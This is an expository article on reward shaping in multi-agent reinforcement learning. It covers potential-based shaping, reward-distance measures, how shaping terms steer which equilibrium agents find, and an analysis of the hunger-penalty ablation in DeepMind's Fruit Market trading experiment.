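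A potential of 3.33 at the checkpoint and 0 elsewhere would pass. Entering still gives a reward of 0.9 × 3.33 = 3. Leaving one step later gives a penalty of 3.33, which is 3 when discounted to the time of entering, so the agent gains nothing from a circuit. Waiting inside the checkpoint gives a penalty of 0.33 per step, which designers may not expect, but the cancellation requires it.

Another common fix is to give the bonus for each checkpoint only once per episode. This stops the circling, but a car that has passed the checkpoint still finishes with 3 more than a car that hasn't, so the bonus is still an incentive to go there. Without discounting, the designer would have to subtract the 3 at the end of the episode to remove that incentive.

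A penalty for an empty stomach also fails. An agent might start with an empty stomach beside a bush that never runs out of fruit. It loses 1 for each step that ends with its stomach empty, and a meal keeps food in its stomach for two steps. Over three steps, the agent can eat and then wait twice, or wait three times. Either way, it ends beside the same bush with an empty stomach. With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties total 0.81 if it eats first and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 if it only waits.

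The hunger penalty can't be made potential-based and still serve its purpose. A potential-based version would reward the agent when it ate and penalise it when its stomach emptied, and over time these would cancel, so going hungry would not reduce its total reward in the long run. Designers add hunger to give agents a reason to eat, so they want it to change which behaviour earns the most reward. Whether it also changes what the agents trade would have to be tested by experiment.

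Lu and colleagues' proof of the converse shows why a failure matters. They build a small world in which an agent can reach a final state directly or by a detour. If the detour collects Δ more shaping than the direct route, they put a task reward of Δ/2 on the direct route. The agent then goes direct when it receives only the task reward, but takes the detour when shaping is added. By the same reasoning, a term that favours one path by 5.43 can overturn any smaller task-reward advantage of the other path.

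For this test, the state has to include everything that affects what happens next, so two paths that end on the same square with the agent holding different fruit don't end in the same state. Passing the test doesn't prove that a term is harmless. If two choices lead to parts of the world that have no later states in common, there are no two paths to compare, yet a bonus in one part can still determine which choice the agent makes. To prove that a term is harmless, the designer has to write down Φ, recover the term from it for every possible step, and check that Φ is zero wherever an episode ends.

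### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Writing down Φ may be impractical when a reward has many terms or is produced by a neural network. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure that compares two reward functions without training anything. It treats them as equivalent if multiplying one by a positive number and then adding potential-based shaping gives the other.

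The calculation has two stages. To remove any potential-based part, EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action that leads from state s to state s′, with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If the reward contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the averages contain the same quantities with the opposite sign, and everything involving Φ cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a sample of steps, and computes the distance

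√((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

An experimenter could compute the distance between the task reward and the full training reward. A clearly positive distance means that the shaping isn't purely potential-based, but it's hard to tell from the distance how much the shaping could change behaviour. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much task return an agent loses by following the best policy for the training reward. With γ = 0.99, that limit is 1,600 times the distance, times the size of the task reward, times a factor of at least 1 that grows when the sample covers the relevant steps poorly. Even at a distance of 0.01, the limit is at least 16 times the size of the task reward. There is no lower limit on the loss, because in an environment where actions have no effect, the best policy for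 either reward earns the same task return.

The averages have a weak point in their sample, which pairs states at random and so includes many steps that could never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for steps unlike those in its training data. This matters less for a hand-coded reward, provided the code can evaluate an impossible step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of data that contain few of the possible steps.

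EPIC also assumes that episodes never end. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the EPIC distance. If the comparison covers only steps within an episode, the distance between the pursuit game's rewards with and without the step penalty is therefore 0, even though the penalty made crashing worthwhile.

The limit on lost return applies only to a single agent in a fixed environment. In the Stag Hunt with the hare bonus, a hunter who switches to hares while the partner sticks to the stag sees its task reward fall from 4 to 3. But the partner has the same bonus and switches too, and both end up with 2. A bonus of 0.9 would have left "both stag" an equilibrium. A small change in the reward can therefore remove an equilibrium and change all the agents' behaviour together, and no measure of the distance between one agent's old and new rewards can rule this out. Such a distance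 is still worth computing for each agent separately, to find terms to examine.

### Two approaches for terms that fail

Shaping that isn't potential-based can also preserve equilibria. In ARMS, Abboud and Gal replace each agent's reward altogether. They prove that, with the other agents' policies fixed, an agent's best responses stay the same if the new reward ranks all of the agent's possible episodes in the same order as the old one. If this holds for every agent, the set of Nash equilibria also stays the same. The new reward can be as dense as the designer likes, as long as it preserves this order.

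The theorem requires a deterministic environment, and its proof also requires the other agents to act deterministically, because once an agent has to weigh probabilities, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. In the Stag Hunt, for example, raising the reward for a shared stag from 4 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged, and "both stag" and "both hare" remain equilibria. But in the third equilibrium, where both hunters randomise, the probability that each hunts the stag falls from 2/3 to 2/9.

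In practice, ARMS trains a neural network to rank pairs of 16-step segments as the task reward would. Abboud and Gal tested it on agents that repeatedly had to find their way to new targets on a crowded grid. Agents earned 0.01 for each waypoint they entered, but the environment delivered these rewards only every 20 steps, so some segments contained no task reward at all. A ranking learned from such data can't be exact, so the theorem doesn't cover the reward the agents trained on.

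The learned reward sped up training. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms, total waypoint reward averaged over ten runs was 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with potential-based shaping by distance and 2,156 with ARMS. But under the same settings, the whole group of ARMS agents reached only about one target every two episodes. They had learned to step back and forth over waypoints. When Abboud and Gal made the agents explore much more, the group reached about eight targets per episode, though this varied widely between evaluation runs.

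A reward for entering waypoints is a checkpoint bonus that agents can collect repeatedly by moving in circles. It was part of the environment's original reward, so a method that preserved the equilibria of that reward would have preserved this flaw too. Anyone relying on a proof that a method preserves equilibria should first apply the equal-path test to the task reward itself.

Urgun and Gungor make no attempt to preserve equilibria. They measure the incentives that a candidate reward creates and repair the ones that look wrong. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, receives the results of their replay test together with the training records, rewrites the terms responsible, and tries out the new version in short training runs. The search keeps the version with the highest task return. In the Overcooked layout with the dividing counter, one full training run of each version gave these results:

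| Version of the reward | Advantage of picking up a worthless soup over standing still | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for worthless soups | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Shared credit for useful ingredients added | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Pickup advantage corrected | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Pickup corrected, supplier credited for good soups | −0.01 | 128.7 |

The large jump came with the shared credit, while turning the small remaining advantage of a worthless soup negative hardly mattered.

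In five new training runs, the final version reached an average return of 87.2, compared with 65.6 for the hand-made bonuses and 37.3 for a version the same model designed without the incentive measurements. The 95% interval for its lead over the hand-made bonuses runs from −8.8 to 50.3, so five runs aren't enough to tell whether it's better. In the foraging game, it reached 0.882 of the maximum, compared with 0.664 for the hand-made reward.

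The foraging result also shows how such measurements differ from a proof. The hand-made reward there was potential-based: a discounted difference in distance to the nearest food. The measurements still flagged it, because it gave an agent 0.056 on average for approaching its own nearest food when this took the pair away from food they could collect together. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the agent loses this reward later, and there is no incentive over the whole episode. The reward can still make the cooperative behaviour harder to find, which looking one step ahead can reveal but the algebra can't.

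The measurements are more useful than the repaired reward for a claim about emergence, because the search selected for cooperation by keeping whichever version of the reward made the chefs deliver the most soup.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

A proof that shaping is potential-based shows that the set of equilibria is unchanged, but it doesn't show how learning will proceed. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, given the same experiences, an agent with such shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates of each state's value are higher by Φ. Under the usual conditions for convergence, a single learner that explores enough will eventually correct this initial offset. With several learners, one agent's offset also affects what the others experience and learn. In a small coordination game, Devlin and Kudenko's agents settled on different equilibria depending on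 the potential.

The theorem also holds the other agents' policies fixed, although these change during training. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen but not when they are all learning at once. Learning may also fail to reach an equilibrium.

The standard advice is to set the potential to the value of each state under the best policy, which is ideal for a single agent because it then only has to look one step ahead. In a game with several equilibria, though, states have different values in each. The start of the Stag Hunt is worth 4 if both hunters go for the stag and 2 if both go for hares, so a designer who follows the advice has to decide which equilibrium to aim for. If the agents then hunt stags together, the proof shows that the shaping didn't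 make this an equilibrium, but without the shaping they might have hunted hares.

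## How a term can decide which strategy is found

A shaping term can lead agents to one equilibrium instead of another and then disappear. This can happen in a simpler version of the Stag Hunt above, where a hare is always worth 3. As before, two hunters who go for the stag together get 4 each, and a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, hunting the stag is worth 4p on average, which is more than 3 only if p is above 0.75.

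Untrained hunters choose at random, so p starts at one half. The stag is then worth 2 and the hare 3, so both hunters drift towards hunting hares, as before. If the designer adds a bonus of 1.5 for every attempt at the stag, successful or not, the stag is worth 4p + 1.5 and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.375.

| Probability that the partner hunts stag | Hare | Stag | Stag with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
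| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

With the bonus, hunters who start at p = 0.5 both shift towards the stag, and p rises. Once p passes 0.75, the designer can remove the bonus and the hunters will keep hunting the stag, because it is now worth more than the hare even without the bonus. If the designer removes the bonus when p is 0.7, the hunters drift back to hares.

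This is a discovery effect. Neither trained hunter would gain by switching to hares, and a log of the final episodes contains no bonus, yet the same hunters would have ended up with hares if the designer had never given them one. Checking for changed equilibria would also have given little warning, because "both hare" remains an equilibrium even while the bonus is in place. A hunter who tries the stag alone gets 1.5 instead of 3. Any bonus above 1 is enough to turn hunters who start at one half towards the stag, but only a bonus above 3 would remove the "both hare" equilibrium.

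A penalty can do the reverse. Suppose the hunters start at p = 0.8, perhaps because they first trained in an easier environment, and each attempt at the stag carries an effort penalty of 0.5. An attempt is then worth 2.7 on average, so they give up on the stag, although catching it together would still give each of them 3.5.

### Penalties that trained agents never pay

The reward for failing alone matters too. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, worked out how often hunters can find the stag if their starting probabilities are random. Let a be the reward for a shared stag and c the reward for hunting it alone. A hare is worth b if the partner hunts the stag and d if the partner hunts hares too. Hunting the stag then pays only if the partner does so with a probability above

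1/(1 + ε), where ε = (a − b)/(d − c)

If both hunters start below this threshold, both give up on the stag. When every starting probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that happens in 1/(1 + ε)² of all runs, so the chance of finding the stag is at most

1 − 1/(1 + ε)²

For the hunters above, ε is 1/3 and the limit is 7/16, or about 44%. With the bonus, the same reasoning gives a limit of 86%.

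Tang and colleagues also trained hunters with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, setting a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1 and varying the penalty c from −5 to −100. By the formula, the chance of success is at most about 27% at −5 and 2% at −100. In ten runs for each value, the hunters rarely found the stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

Neither agent incurs this penalty when both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, so the penalty can determine which of these outcomes training reaches without appearing in the trained agents' rewards.

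### Why agents rarely find joint behaviour by chance

The hunters chose the stag half the time at the start. In a larger world, an agent has many other things to do, and the chance to cooperate may be brief. Suppose two agents each independently try a joint action, such as lifting a heavy box, on 5% of steps. Both try at once on only one step in 400, so each agent's attempts fail 19 times out of 20, and training makes them rarer still.

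*Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem relative overgeneralisation. Agents settle for an easier, worse strategy because the actions that make up the best one look bad to each agent separately. More random exploration doesn't necessarily help, since the joint action looks bad because the partner acts at random.

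The number of possible action combinations also grows quickly with the number of agents. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) proves that n agents choosing at random among L actions each need on average more than nLⁿ ln L steps to try every combination at least once. With six actions, this lower bound is about 129 steps for two agents and 9,300 for four.

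One remedy is to reward agents for novelty. Toquebiau and colleagues give the whole team a bonus when the combination of its members' observations is new. A bonus for each agent's own new observations would lead agents to explore separately, whereas a joint bonus also rewards familiar positions in new combinations. The joint bonus shrinks as the combinations become familiar, so it may contribute almost nothing by the end of training. It is still a shaping term, and it can decide which strategy the agents find, as the bonus for trying the stag can.

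Researchers are still working out how to design exploration bonuses. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes a reward for each agent's contribution to joint exploration, which reduces duplicated effort and speeds up learning in tasks with sparse rewards. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) warns that exploration bonuses can overwhelm the task reward. When one agent explores, the team's reward temporarily drops, and its teammates may abandon the coordination they had learned in response.

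Agents sometimes find joint behaviour without any such bonus. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, each agent learns from whatever outcome the group reached, as if that had been the goal, so it can learn how its actions affect the group before the group has ever succeeded. In four environments this was the only method of those compared that succeeded at all, and in a fifth it almost tripled the win rate. A claim that agents need a shaping term to find a behaviour therefore holds only for a particular learning algorithm and amount of training.

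### Two potentials with the same equilibria

Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, so if it changes where agents end up, it must do so by changing how they learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in the game described earlier, where a safe route pays 9 and a risky one pays 10 if the agents' actions match and −10 if they don't. They gave the start a potential of 5 and the risky junction a potential of 10. One group of agents also had a potential of 15 where the actions match, and another had that potential where they don't. Each experiment ran for 100,000 episodes, with 100 repeats.

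| Shaping | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Matching actions 72% of the time |
| Potential of 15 for matching | Matching actions 100% of the time |
| Potential of 15 for not matching | The safe route, with matching at 0% |
| Plain bonuses, including 30 for not matching | Not matching |

The third group didn't learn to mismatch, even though the potential steered them towards it, because mismatching was not an equilibrium. They probably settled on the safe route because the potential drew them into mismatches early on, each of which lost them 10. The first agent then learned to avoid the junction, so the two stopped practising coordination there. The plain bonuses in the last row did change the equilibria, because a bonus of 30 outweighs a loss of 10.

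An observer might conclude from the second group alone that agents in this game learn to coordinate, or from the third alone that they learn to play safe. Each group's behaviour is stable under the task reward, so checking stability would not reveal that a potential had determined which behaviour the agents learned.

In *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017) found a similar contrast with 50 agents. The agents are tourists who choose among five sections of a beach. They share a reward for keeping the sections close to their ideal capacity and for mixing two types of tourist. Because the beach has far too many tourists, the best solutions crowd most of them into one section and leave the others pleasant.

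The problem has 12 solutions in which neither goal can improve without harming the other. Over 50 runs, agents without shaping found none of them. Agents with a potential that favoured the middle section found 10, and agents with a potential that spread them evenly found one. In a larger version with 100 tourists, none of the three groups found any such solution, and agents with the even-spread potential did worse on average than agents without shaping.

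Mannion and colleagues chose the successful potential knowing that one section had to be sacrificed, so it already contained part of the solution. A reader who didn't know this could easily mistake the crowded beach for self-sacrifice that the tourists had learned on their own.

### Starting estimates can do the same job

Devlin and Kudenko's agents used Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed:

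Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

The equivalence between shaping and higher starting estimates, which Wiewiora first published in 2003, follows from this rule. Suppose a shaped learner and an unshaped one with the higher start have had the same experiences and changed their estimates by the same amounts. In the next update, the shaped learner has an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in its reward. The unshaped learner gets the same two terms from its estimates: γΦ(s′) from the discounted estimate of the next state, and −Φ(s) from subtracting the estimate of the current one. The two updates are therefore equal, and so are all later ones.

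The unshaped learner's estimates stay higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most policies depend only on the differences between the estimates for a state's actions, and with such a policy both learners have the same probability of choosing any given action. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learners.

An experimenter who removes a shaping term but leaves the starting estimates tuned may therefore not have removed the term's effect. Even a default estimate of zero affects exploration. It encourages exploration when all rewards are negative, because untried actions look better than they are, but makes those actions look worse than they are when rewards are positive. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose estimates start too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal, whereas high starting estimates reduce this to polynomial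 time in a deterministic world.

Even with an ideal potential, learning depends on these initial estimates. If the potential equals each state's true value, the best action in every state has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows in a 25-by-25 grid world that untried actions look as good as the best one if all estimates start at 0, but if the estimates start slightly lower, the first good action the agent tries immediately looks better than the untried ones.

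*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) argues that shaping and starting estimates have the same effect only under unrealistically strict conditions, because the proof assumes that both learners have the same experiences. This assumption is less restrictive than it seems for learners that keep a table of estimates, because the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities after any shared history and so are equally likely to have the same experiences next. The equivalence is less certain for neural networks, which most experiments on emergent behaviour use, because changing one estimate also changes others.

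Starting estimates can also make cooperation more reliable. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) had two agents play the game repeatedly, each remembering only the previous round. Each agent got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got nothing. One agent began with estimates taken from a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. The other was an ordinary Q-learner whose estimates started at zero.

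Across 1,000 runs, the median reward was almost the same whether one agent started with the Pavlov estimates (2.786) or both started from zero (2.781). The shaping mainly improved the bad runs, raising the lower quartile of average reward from 1.51 to 2.25. Agents with either starting point learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, earning almost 4, so the Pavlov estimates had not made the agent generally cooperative.

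Babes and colleagues found that the benefit of shaping was sensitive to the learning rate. Some of the benefit may also have come from high initial estimates alone. With γ = 0.9 and no random moves, Pavlov's values are 30 after a round in which both players made the same choice and 28 after any other round, so the shaped agent started much higher in every state. A third group with initial estimates of 30 in every state would have separated the effect of high estimates from the effect of favouring Pavlov.

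### Training under many rewards

Tang and colleagues used this sensitivity to rewards to find strategies. Their method, reward randomisation, trains separate pairs of agents on many random versions of the reward function. It then tests every pair in the original game, picks the best, and trains that pair further on the original reward. They proved that in the Stag Hunt, N such runs find the stag with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ if all four rewards are drawn at random between −1 and 1. This lower bound is 92% for five runs and more than 99% for ten, however unlikely the stag is under the original reward.

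They also tried the method in larger games. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a small grid earn 2 for an apple and 5 each for catching a monster together, but an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2. Some pairs that trained without the apple reward or the penalty learned to stand together in a corner and wait for the monster. After further training on the original reward, the agents learned to meet first and then walk towards the monster together. Standard training settled on a worse strategy, even with shared rewards or bonuses for exploration.

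In another game, Escalation, two agents earn 1 each for standing on a lit square together. An agent that steps there alone receives a penalty, which grows with the length of their cooperation. This penalty kept agents from finding the best strategy for the original game, and removing the penalty during training was enough for them to find it.

The third game was a two-player version of Agar.io, in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. In the setting without a penalty for losing mass, agents trained on the original reward never hunted together, even with a novelty bonus, and earned about 3.2. The best pair trained on random rewards had received no reward for eating each other. After further training on the original reward, that pair earned 8.9. The agents hunted together and took turns letting the other eat part of them, so that both kept growing.

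Each result comes from three seeds, in games that Tang and colleagues chose because they have a hard-to-find cooperative equilibrium. Even so, the results show that the reward function at the end of training is an incomplete record of what shaped the agents' behaviour. Someone who inspected only the last phase of the Agar.io experiment would see the original reward and miss the earlier phase that changed which strategy the agents found.

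An experimenter can also use the method to check a claim, by training under varied rewards, returning every pair of agents to the task reward, and seeing which strategies survive further training. If several do, the task allows all of them, and something else must explain why the published agents learned the one they did.

### Different behaviours under one reward

Something other than a reward term may explain which strategy agents find. Terry (2023), in the University of Maryland dissertation *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Systems for Evaluation and Applications to Complex Systems*, kept the rewards of 12 multi-agent systems fixed and varied the seed and the hyperparameters (settings of the learning algorithm, such as its learning rate). A search tried 150 to 400 combinations of settings for each system. Terry then retrained agents ten times with each of the 16 best combinations,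 discarded agents that scored below a threshold, and sorted videos of the rest by eye.

The abstract reports over a hundred behaviours, most of them unknown to the environments' authors. But the counts in the dissertation's table add up to 86, and 63 of these come from four versions of one game, Pistonball, in which a row of pistons rolls a ball along. Many are combinations, such as building a ramp and then pushing the ball with a wave, so a stricter observer would count fewer. Terry describes the finding that most were new to the authors as anecdotal. The 12 systems are eight environments, some in several versions.

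The differences were larger in Harvest, where 16 agents gather apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Some agents guarded a patch, alone or together, while others roamed the whole field or stripped it bare. With one set of hyperparameters, Terry recorded guarding by single agents eight times and no overharvesting. With another set, overharvesting appeared three times and guarding twice. Two experimenters using the same environment and rewards could therefore have published opposite accounts of whether agents learn to protect a shared resource.

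Across the environments with more than two behaviours, only one set of hyperparameters, in one environment, produced every behaviour the search had found there. Terry argues that this casts doubt on studies that draw scientific conclusions from a single set of hyperparameters, including a well-known simulation of tax policy and a study of why fish swim in schools. The doubt is reasonable, but finding several behaviours in these games doesn't show that the tax or fish simulations also have several.

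A single successful run is enough to show that agents can learn to guard apples under a given reward. To say that the task leads agents to guard apples, an experimenter needs to know how often they do so across seeds and reasonable hyperparameters, and what agents learned in the other runs. A claim about a shaping term needs the same evidence. If guarding disappears from one run after the term is removed, the agents may have learned another behaviour that was also possible with the term in place.

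## Removing one term and retraining: the fruit-trading experiment

An experimenter can remove a reward term before, during or after training. Removing it after training changes only how the agents are scored. Because each option tests something different, an experimenter who tries only one may be unable to tell an incentive effect from a discovery effect.

### Three points at which to remove a term

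The least demanding test leaves the trained agents unchanged and recalculates their rewards without the term. The experimenter does this for recorded episodes and for episodes in which one agent drops the behaviour while the others carry on as before. If that agent's total reward is higher when it drops the behaviour, the term was sustaining the behaviour. The comparison is difficult because an agent can drop a behaviour in many ways, and the experimenter has to find the one that yields the most reward. Some agents also observe their own rewards. For these, the experimenter should change the score but not what the agents see, or they will act under conditions they never trained in.

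Alternatively, the experimenter can switch the term off and let the trained agents go on learning. This shows whether the behaviour lasts once the agents can adjust to the missing term and to each other's adjustments. A second group should train for equally long with the term still in place, because behaviour can drift for other reasons. If the behaviour lasts, the experimenter should check that the agents still try alternatives, since agents that have stopped exploring will keep almost any habit. A short dip doesn't mean much, because the learners' estimates of future reward still include the term when it disappears and take a while to adjust.

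Training new agents from scratch without the term takes the most compute of the tests. It shows whether agents find the behaviour unaided within a given amount of training, but if they don't, either effect could explain it.

| Would a trained agent gain by dropping the behaviour, scored without the term? | Further training without the term | Training from scratch without the term | Likely reading |
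|---|---|---|---|
| No | Behaviour lasts | Behaviour appears | Agents didn't need the term |
| No | Behaviour lasts | Behaviour doesn't appear | Discovery effect |
| Yes | Behaviour fades | Behaviour doesn't appear | Incentive effect |
| No | Behaviour fades | Either | The behaviour pays, but learning is too unsteady to hold on to it, or the scoring missed a better alternative |
| Yes | Behaviour lasts | Either | Further training was too short, or the agents have stopped exploring |

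*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) provides a small example in which the effects occur separately. Two learners repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each has one adjustable number that sets its probability of cooperating. A separate program, the planner, observes their choices and gives extra rewards and penalties to raise the pair's total task reward. In all three games below, mutual cooperation gives each learner 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. The games differ in what each learner gets when one cooperates and the other defects.

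| Game | Reward for cooperating with a cooperator | Reward for defecting against a cooperator | Without the planner from the start | Planner switched off after 4,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 | No mutual cooperation | Cooperation lasts |
| Chicken | 3 | 3.5 | No mutual cooperation | Cooperation doesn't last |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | No mutual cooperation | Cooperation doesn't last |

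Training from scratch without the planner gives the same result in every game, so it can't show where cooperation depends on continued payments. Comparing the task rewards gives a way to tell. In the Stag Hunt, a learner loses 1 by abandoning a cooperating partner, so the planner only had to get both learners to cooperate in the first place. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner gains by defecting against a cooperating partner, so cooperation depends on the planner's payments. When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and trained the learners for another 4,000 episodes, the results were consistent with this comparison.

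The planner's extra rewards also shrank during training, even in the games that needed them throughout. Once both learners cooperate most of the time, the planner can keep them cooperating with the least extra reward by punishing defection, which by then hardly ever happens. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation would collapse if the planner were switched off, but an experimenter who looked only at the last few hundred episodes would find almost no extra reward and might conclude that the planner no longer mattered.

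### A world designed for trade

The fruit-trading experiment by Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind shows what an experimenter can learn by removing a term that trained agents rarely encounter. Their world, Fruit Market, is a grid with apple trees, banana trees and rings of water. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has ten players, five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers. Each player sees only a 15-by-15 patch of tiles, so it has to move around to find trees and other players.

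At each step, a player standing on a ripe tree has a fixed chance of harvesting two fruit. The tree then takes 50 steps to grow more. An Apple Farmer's chance is 100% at an apple tree and 5% at a banana tree, but it gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. These numbers are reversed for Banana Farmers. A player loses 0.25 reward for each tile it moves and 1 for each step it spends in the water.

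To trade, a player chooses one of 18 offers, such as two apples for one banana. When two players within four tiles of each other have compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit automatically. The reward function has no term for trade, but Johanson and colleagues chose the players' skills and tastes so that trading would increase their reward. An Apple Farmer can harvest two apples in one step. It gets a reward of 2 if it eats them, and 16 if it swaps them for two bananas and eats those. It would have to wait 20 steps on average to harvest two bananas itself.

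Each player also has a hunger counter that starts at 30 and falls by 1 per step. Eating any fruit resets it to 30. When the counter reaches zero, the player loses 1 reward per step until it eats. Eating at least every 30 steps avoids this penalty entirely. A player that never ate would lose 970 in an episode.

For each experiment, Johanson and colleagues trained a new population of 16 agents, each with its own neural network and its own experience. Ten of them played in each episode. Training lasted until the agents had experienced an average of 800 million steps each, or about 800,000 episodes. With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, agents soon learned to harvest the fruit they were good at harvesting and trade it for the fruit they preferred. At first they swapped one apple for one banana, but after 100 million steps they were making about 200 exchanges per episode, mostly of three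 apples for three bananas.

Trained agents almost never incurred the hunger penalty. Johanson and colleagues broke down the rewards in a version with twice as many apple trees, where an Apple Farmer earned just over 1,000 per episode from eating bananas. That is more than 125 bananas, or about one every eight steps, so its hunger counter seldom came near zero. If researchers investigated the reward terms in order of the size of their contribution to the return, the hunger penalty would be one of the last.

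### What happened without hunger

Johanson and colleagues then set the hunger penalty to 0 and trained another population, in a condition they call "No Hunger". The agents still saw their hunger counters fall, so they had the same information as before and only one number in the reward function was different. Virtually no trade appeared, and the agents' collective reward fell considerably. Removing a penalty can't reduce the reward for any particular course of action, so the agents earned less because they had learned to behave differently.

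One explanation is that the agents ate everything they harvested. An agent learns early that eating gives reward, so training makes it eat whatever it has as quickly as possible. If it then tries an offer at random, it has no fruit to give, so the action does nothing. To discover trade, two agents have to keep some fruit, meet, and choose compatible offers. The reward comes later, when they eat what they received, and the learning algorithm has to connect it to the offer. A hunger penalty gives agents a reason to carry a little spare fruit, so some of their random offers can succeed.

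The agents' inventories are consistent with this. During the first tenth of training, agents without the penalty held less than one fruit of each type on average. Agents with the penalty learned to carry a surplus of the fruit they were good at harvesting.

The production records are consistent with a second explanation. With the penalty, Apple Farmers harvested apples almost exclusively. Without it, they harvested mostly bananas, despite the 5% chance of success, because bananas were worth eight times as much to them. An Apple Farmer with only bananas has no reason to sell them. On this account, the problem is that agents produce the fruit they value more, and saving some of it would not solve that.

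The penalty could solve this problem as well. Suppose an Apple Farmer eats its bananas at once and then waits at another banana tree. The chance that it's still waiting after 30 steps is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Averaged over all such waits, hunger reduces its reward by about 4 per harvest, compared with the 16 it gets from two bananas. A single apple prevents the penalty for 30 steps, so an Apple Farmer benefits from collecting a few apples along the way, which also gives it something to sell.

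### A condition that separates the explanations

Both explanations predict that trade will disappear along with the penalty, so comparing "Hunger" with "No Hunger" can't distinguish between them. Johanson and colleagues therefore added a condition, "Restricted No Hunger", which also has no hunger penalty but lowers the 5% harvest chance to 0%. Apple Farmers can then harvest only apples and must trade to get bananas.

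If agents fail to trade only because they eat everything, this restriction shouldn't help, because an Apple Farmer can eat its apples as fast as it harvests them. If they fail because they produce the wrong fruit, trade should appear, because the restriction lets them produce only the right fruit.

| | Hunger | No Hunger | Restricted No Hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step when hungry | −1 | 0 | 0 |
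| Chance of harvesting the preferred fruit | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| What Apple Farmers harvest | Almost only apples | Mostly bananas | Only apples |
| Spare fruit | A surplus of their own produce | Less than one of each type | Almost none at first, then a surplus from about 30 million steps |
| Trade | Appears very quickly | Virtually none | Appears at about 30 million steps |

Trade did appear, so eating everything can't be the whole explanation. But trade took longer to appear than in the population with hunger. Before it did, the agents in Restricted No Hunger harvested plenty of their own fruit and held almost none of it, so they were eating it almost immediately. Johanson and colleagues conclude that producing the wrong fruit prevents trade from getting started, and that eating everything slows it down. The delay was 30 million steps, less than 4% of the 800 million steps of training.

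The result also shows that the hunger penalty was necessary only under some conditions. Without it, agents in the standard world didn't learn to trade, but changing one other parameter from 5% to 0% was enough for them to learn.

### What the design leaves open

The restriction affects more than what agents have to sell. An Apple Farmer can slowly harvest its own bananas in No Hunger but not in Restricted No Hunger, so the restriction gives it more to gain from trade, and this alone might make trade easier to learn. But the restriction also prevents it from eating a banana before its first exchange, so it can't learn beforehand that bananas are worth having, which could make trade harder to learn. Because the delay until 30 million steps reflects several influences, it doesn't measure how much the habit of eating everything matters.

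A fourth population, with both hunger and restricted harvesting, would have helped because it would differ from the other restricted population only in the hunger penalty. All agents in both would produce fruit they can sell. If trade appeared sooner with hunger, a likely reason would be the spare fruit that hunger encourages agents to carry.

The inventory records have a similar weakness. In Restricted No Hunger, agents began to carry spare fruit at about the same time as they began to trade, so the records can't show which came first. Carrying fruit makes it possible to discover trade, but an agent that already trades also has a reason to carry fruit. The number of offers that agents make while they have fruit to offer would be more informative, because under the first explanation they hardly ever get the chance to make one.

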